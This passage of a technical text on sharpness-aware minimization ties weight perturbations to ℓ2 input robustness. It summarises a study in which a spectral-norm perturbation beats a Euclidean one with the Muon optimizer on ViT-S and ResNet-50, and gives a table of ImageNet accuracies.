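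E has size ‖Wδ‖₂/‖x‖₂ in both the spectral and Frobenius norms. So if a network labels x correctly under every change to W of size at most ρ, it also resists every ℓ2 attack on x of size at most ρ‖x‖₂/‖W‖sp. SAM doesn't guarantee this, because it uses only one approximate worst-case weight change per batch, spreads that change over all layers, and reduces an average loss.

SAM's weight perturbation has a norm of its own, usually the Euclidean length of all the parameters together. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, replaced it with the spectral norm of each layer. For a given ρ, this permits a larger change overall, since every singular value of the perturbation can equal ρ. They trained ViT-S and ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images, with three seeds per setting, and measured standard accuracy:

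| Network and optimizer | No weight perturbation | Euclidean | Spectral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S, AdamW | 74.26% | **79.17%** | 78.71% |
| ViT-S, Muon | 74.95% | 79.97% | **80.23%** |
| ResNet-50, SGD | 77.35% | **77.99%** | 77.77% |
| ResNet-50, Muon | 77.05% | 77.84% | **78.55%** |

The spectral perturbation works better than the Euclidean one with Muon and worse with the other optimizers. Zhong and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that Muon's weight matrices may use more independent directions, so a spectral perturbation may do less damage to what the network can represent. The "robustness" in their subtitle refers to changes in the weights, and their main experiments include no adversarial images. Running the same combinations with adversarial training would test whether matching the perturbation's norm to the optimizer's also improves robust accuracy.
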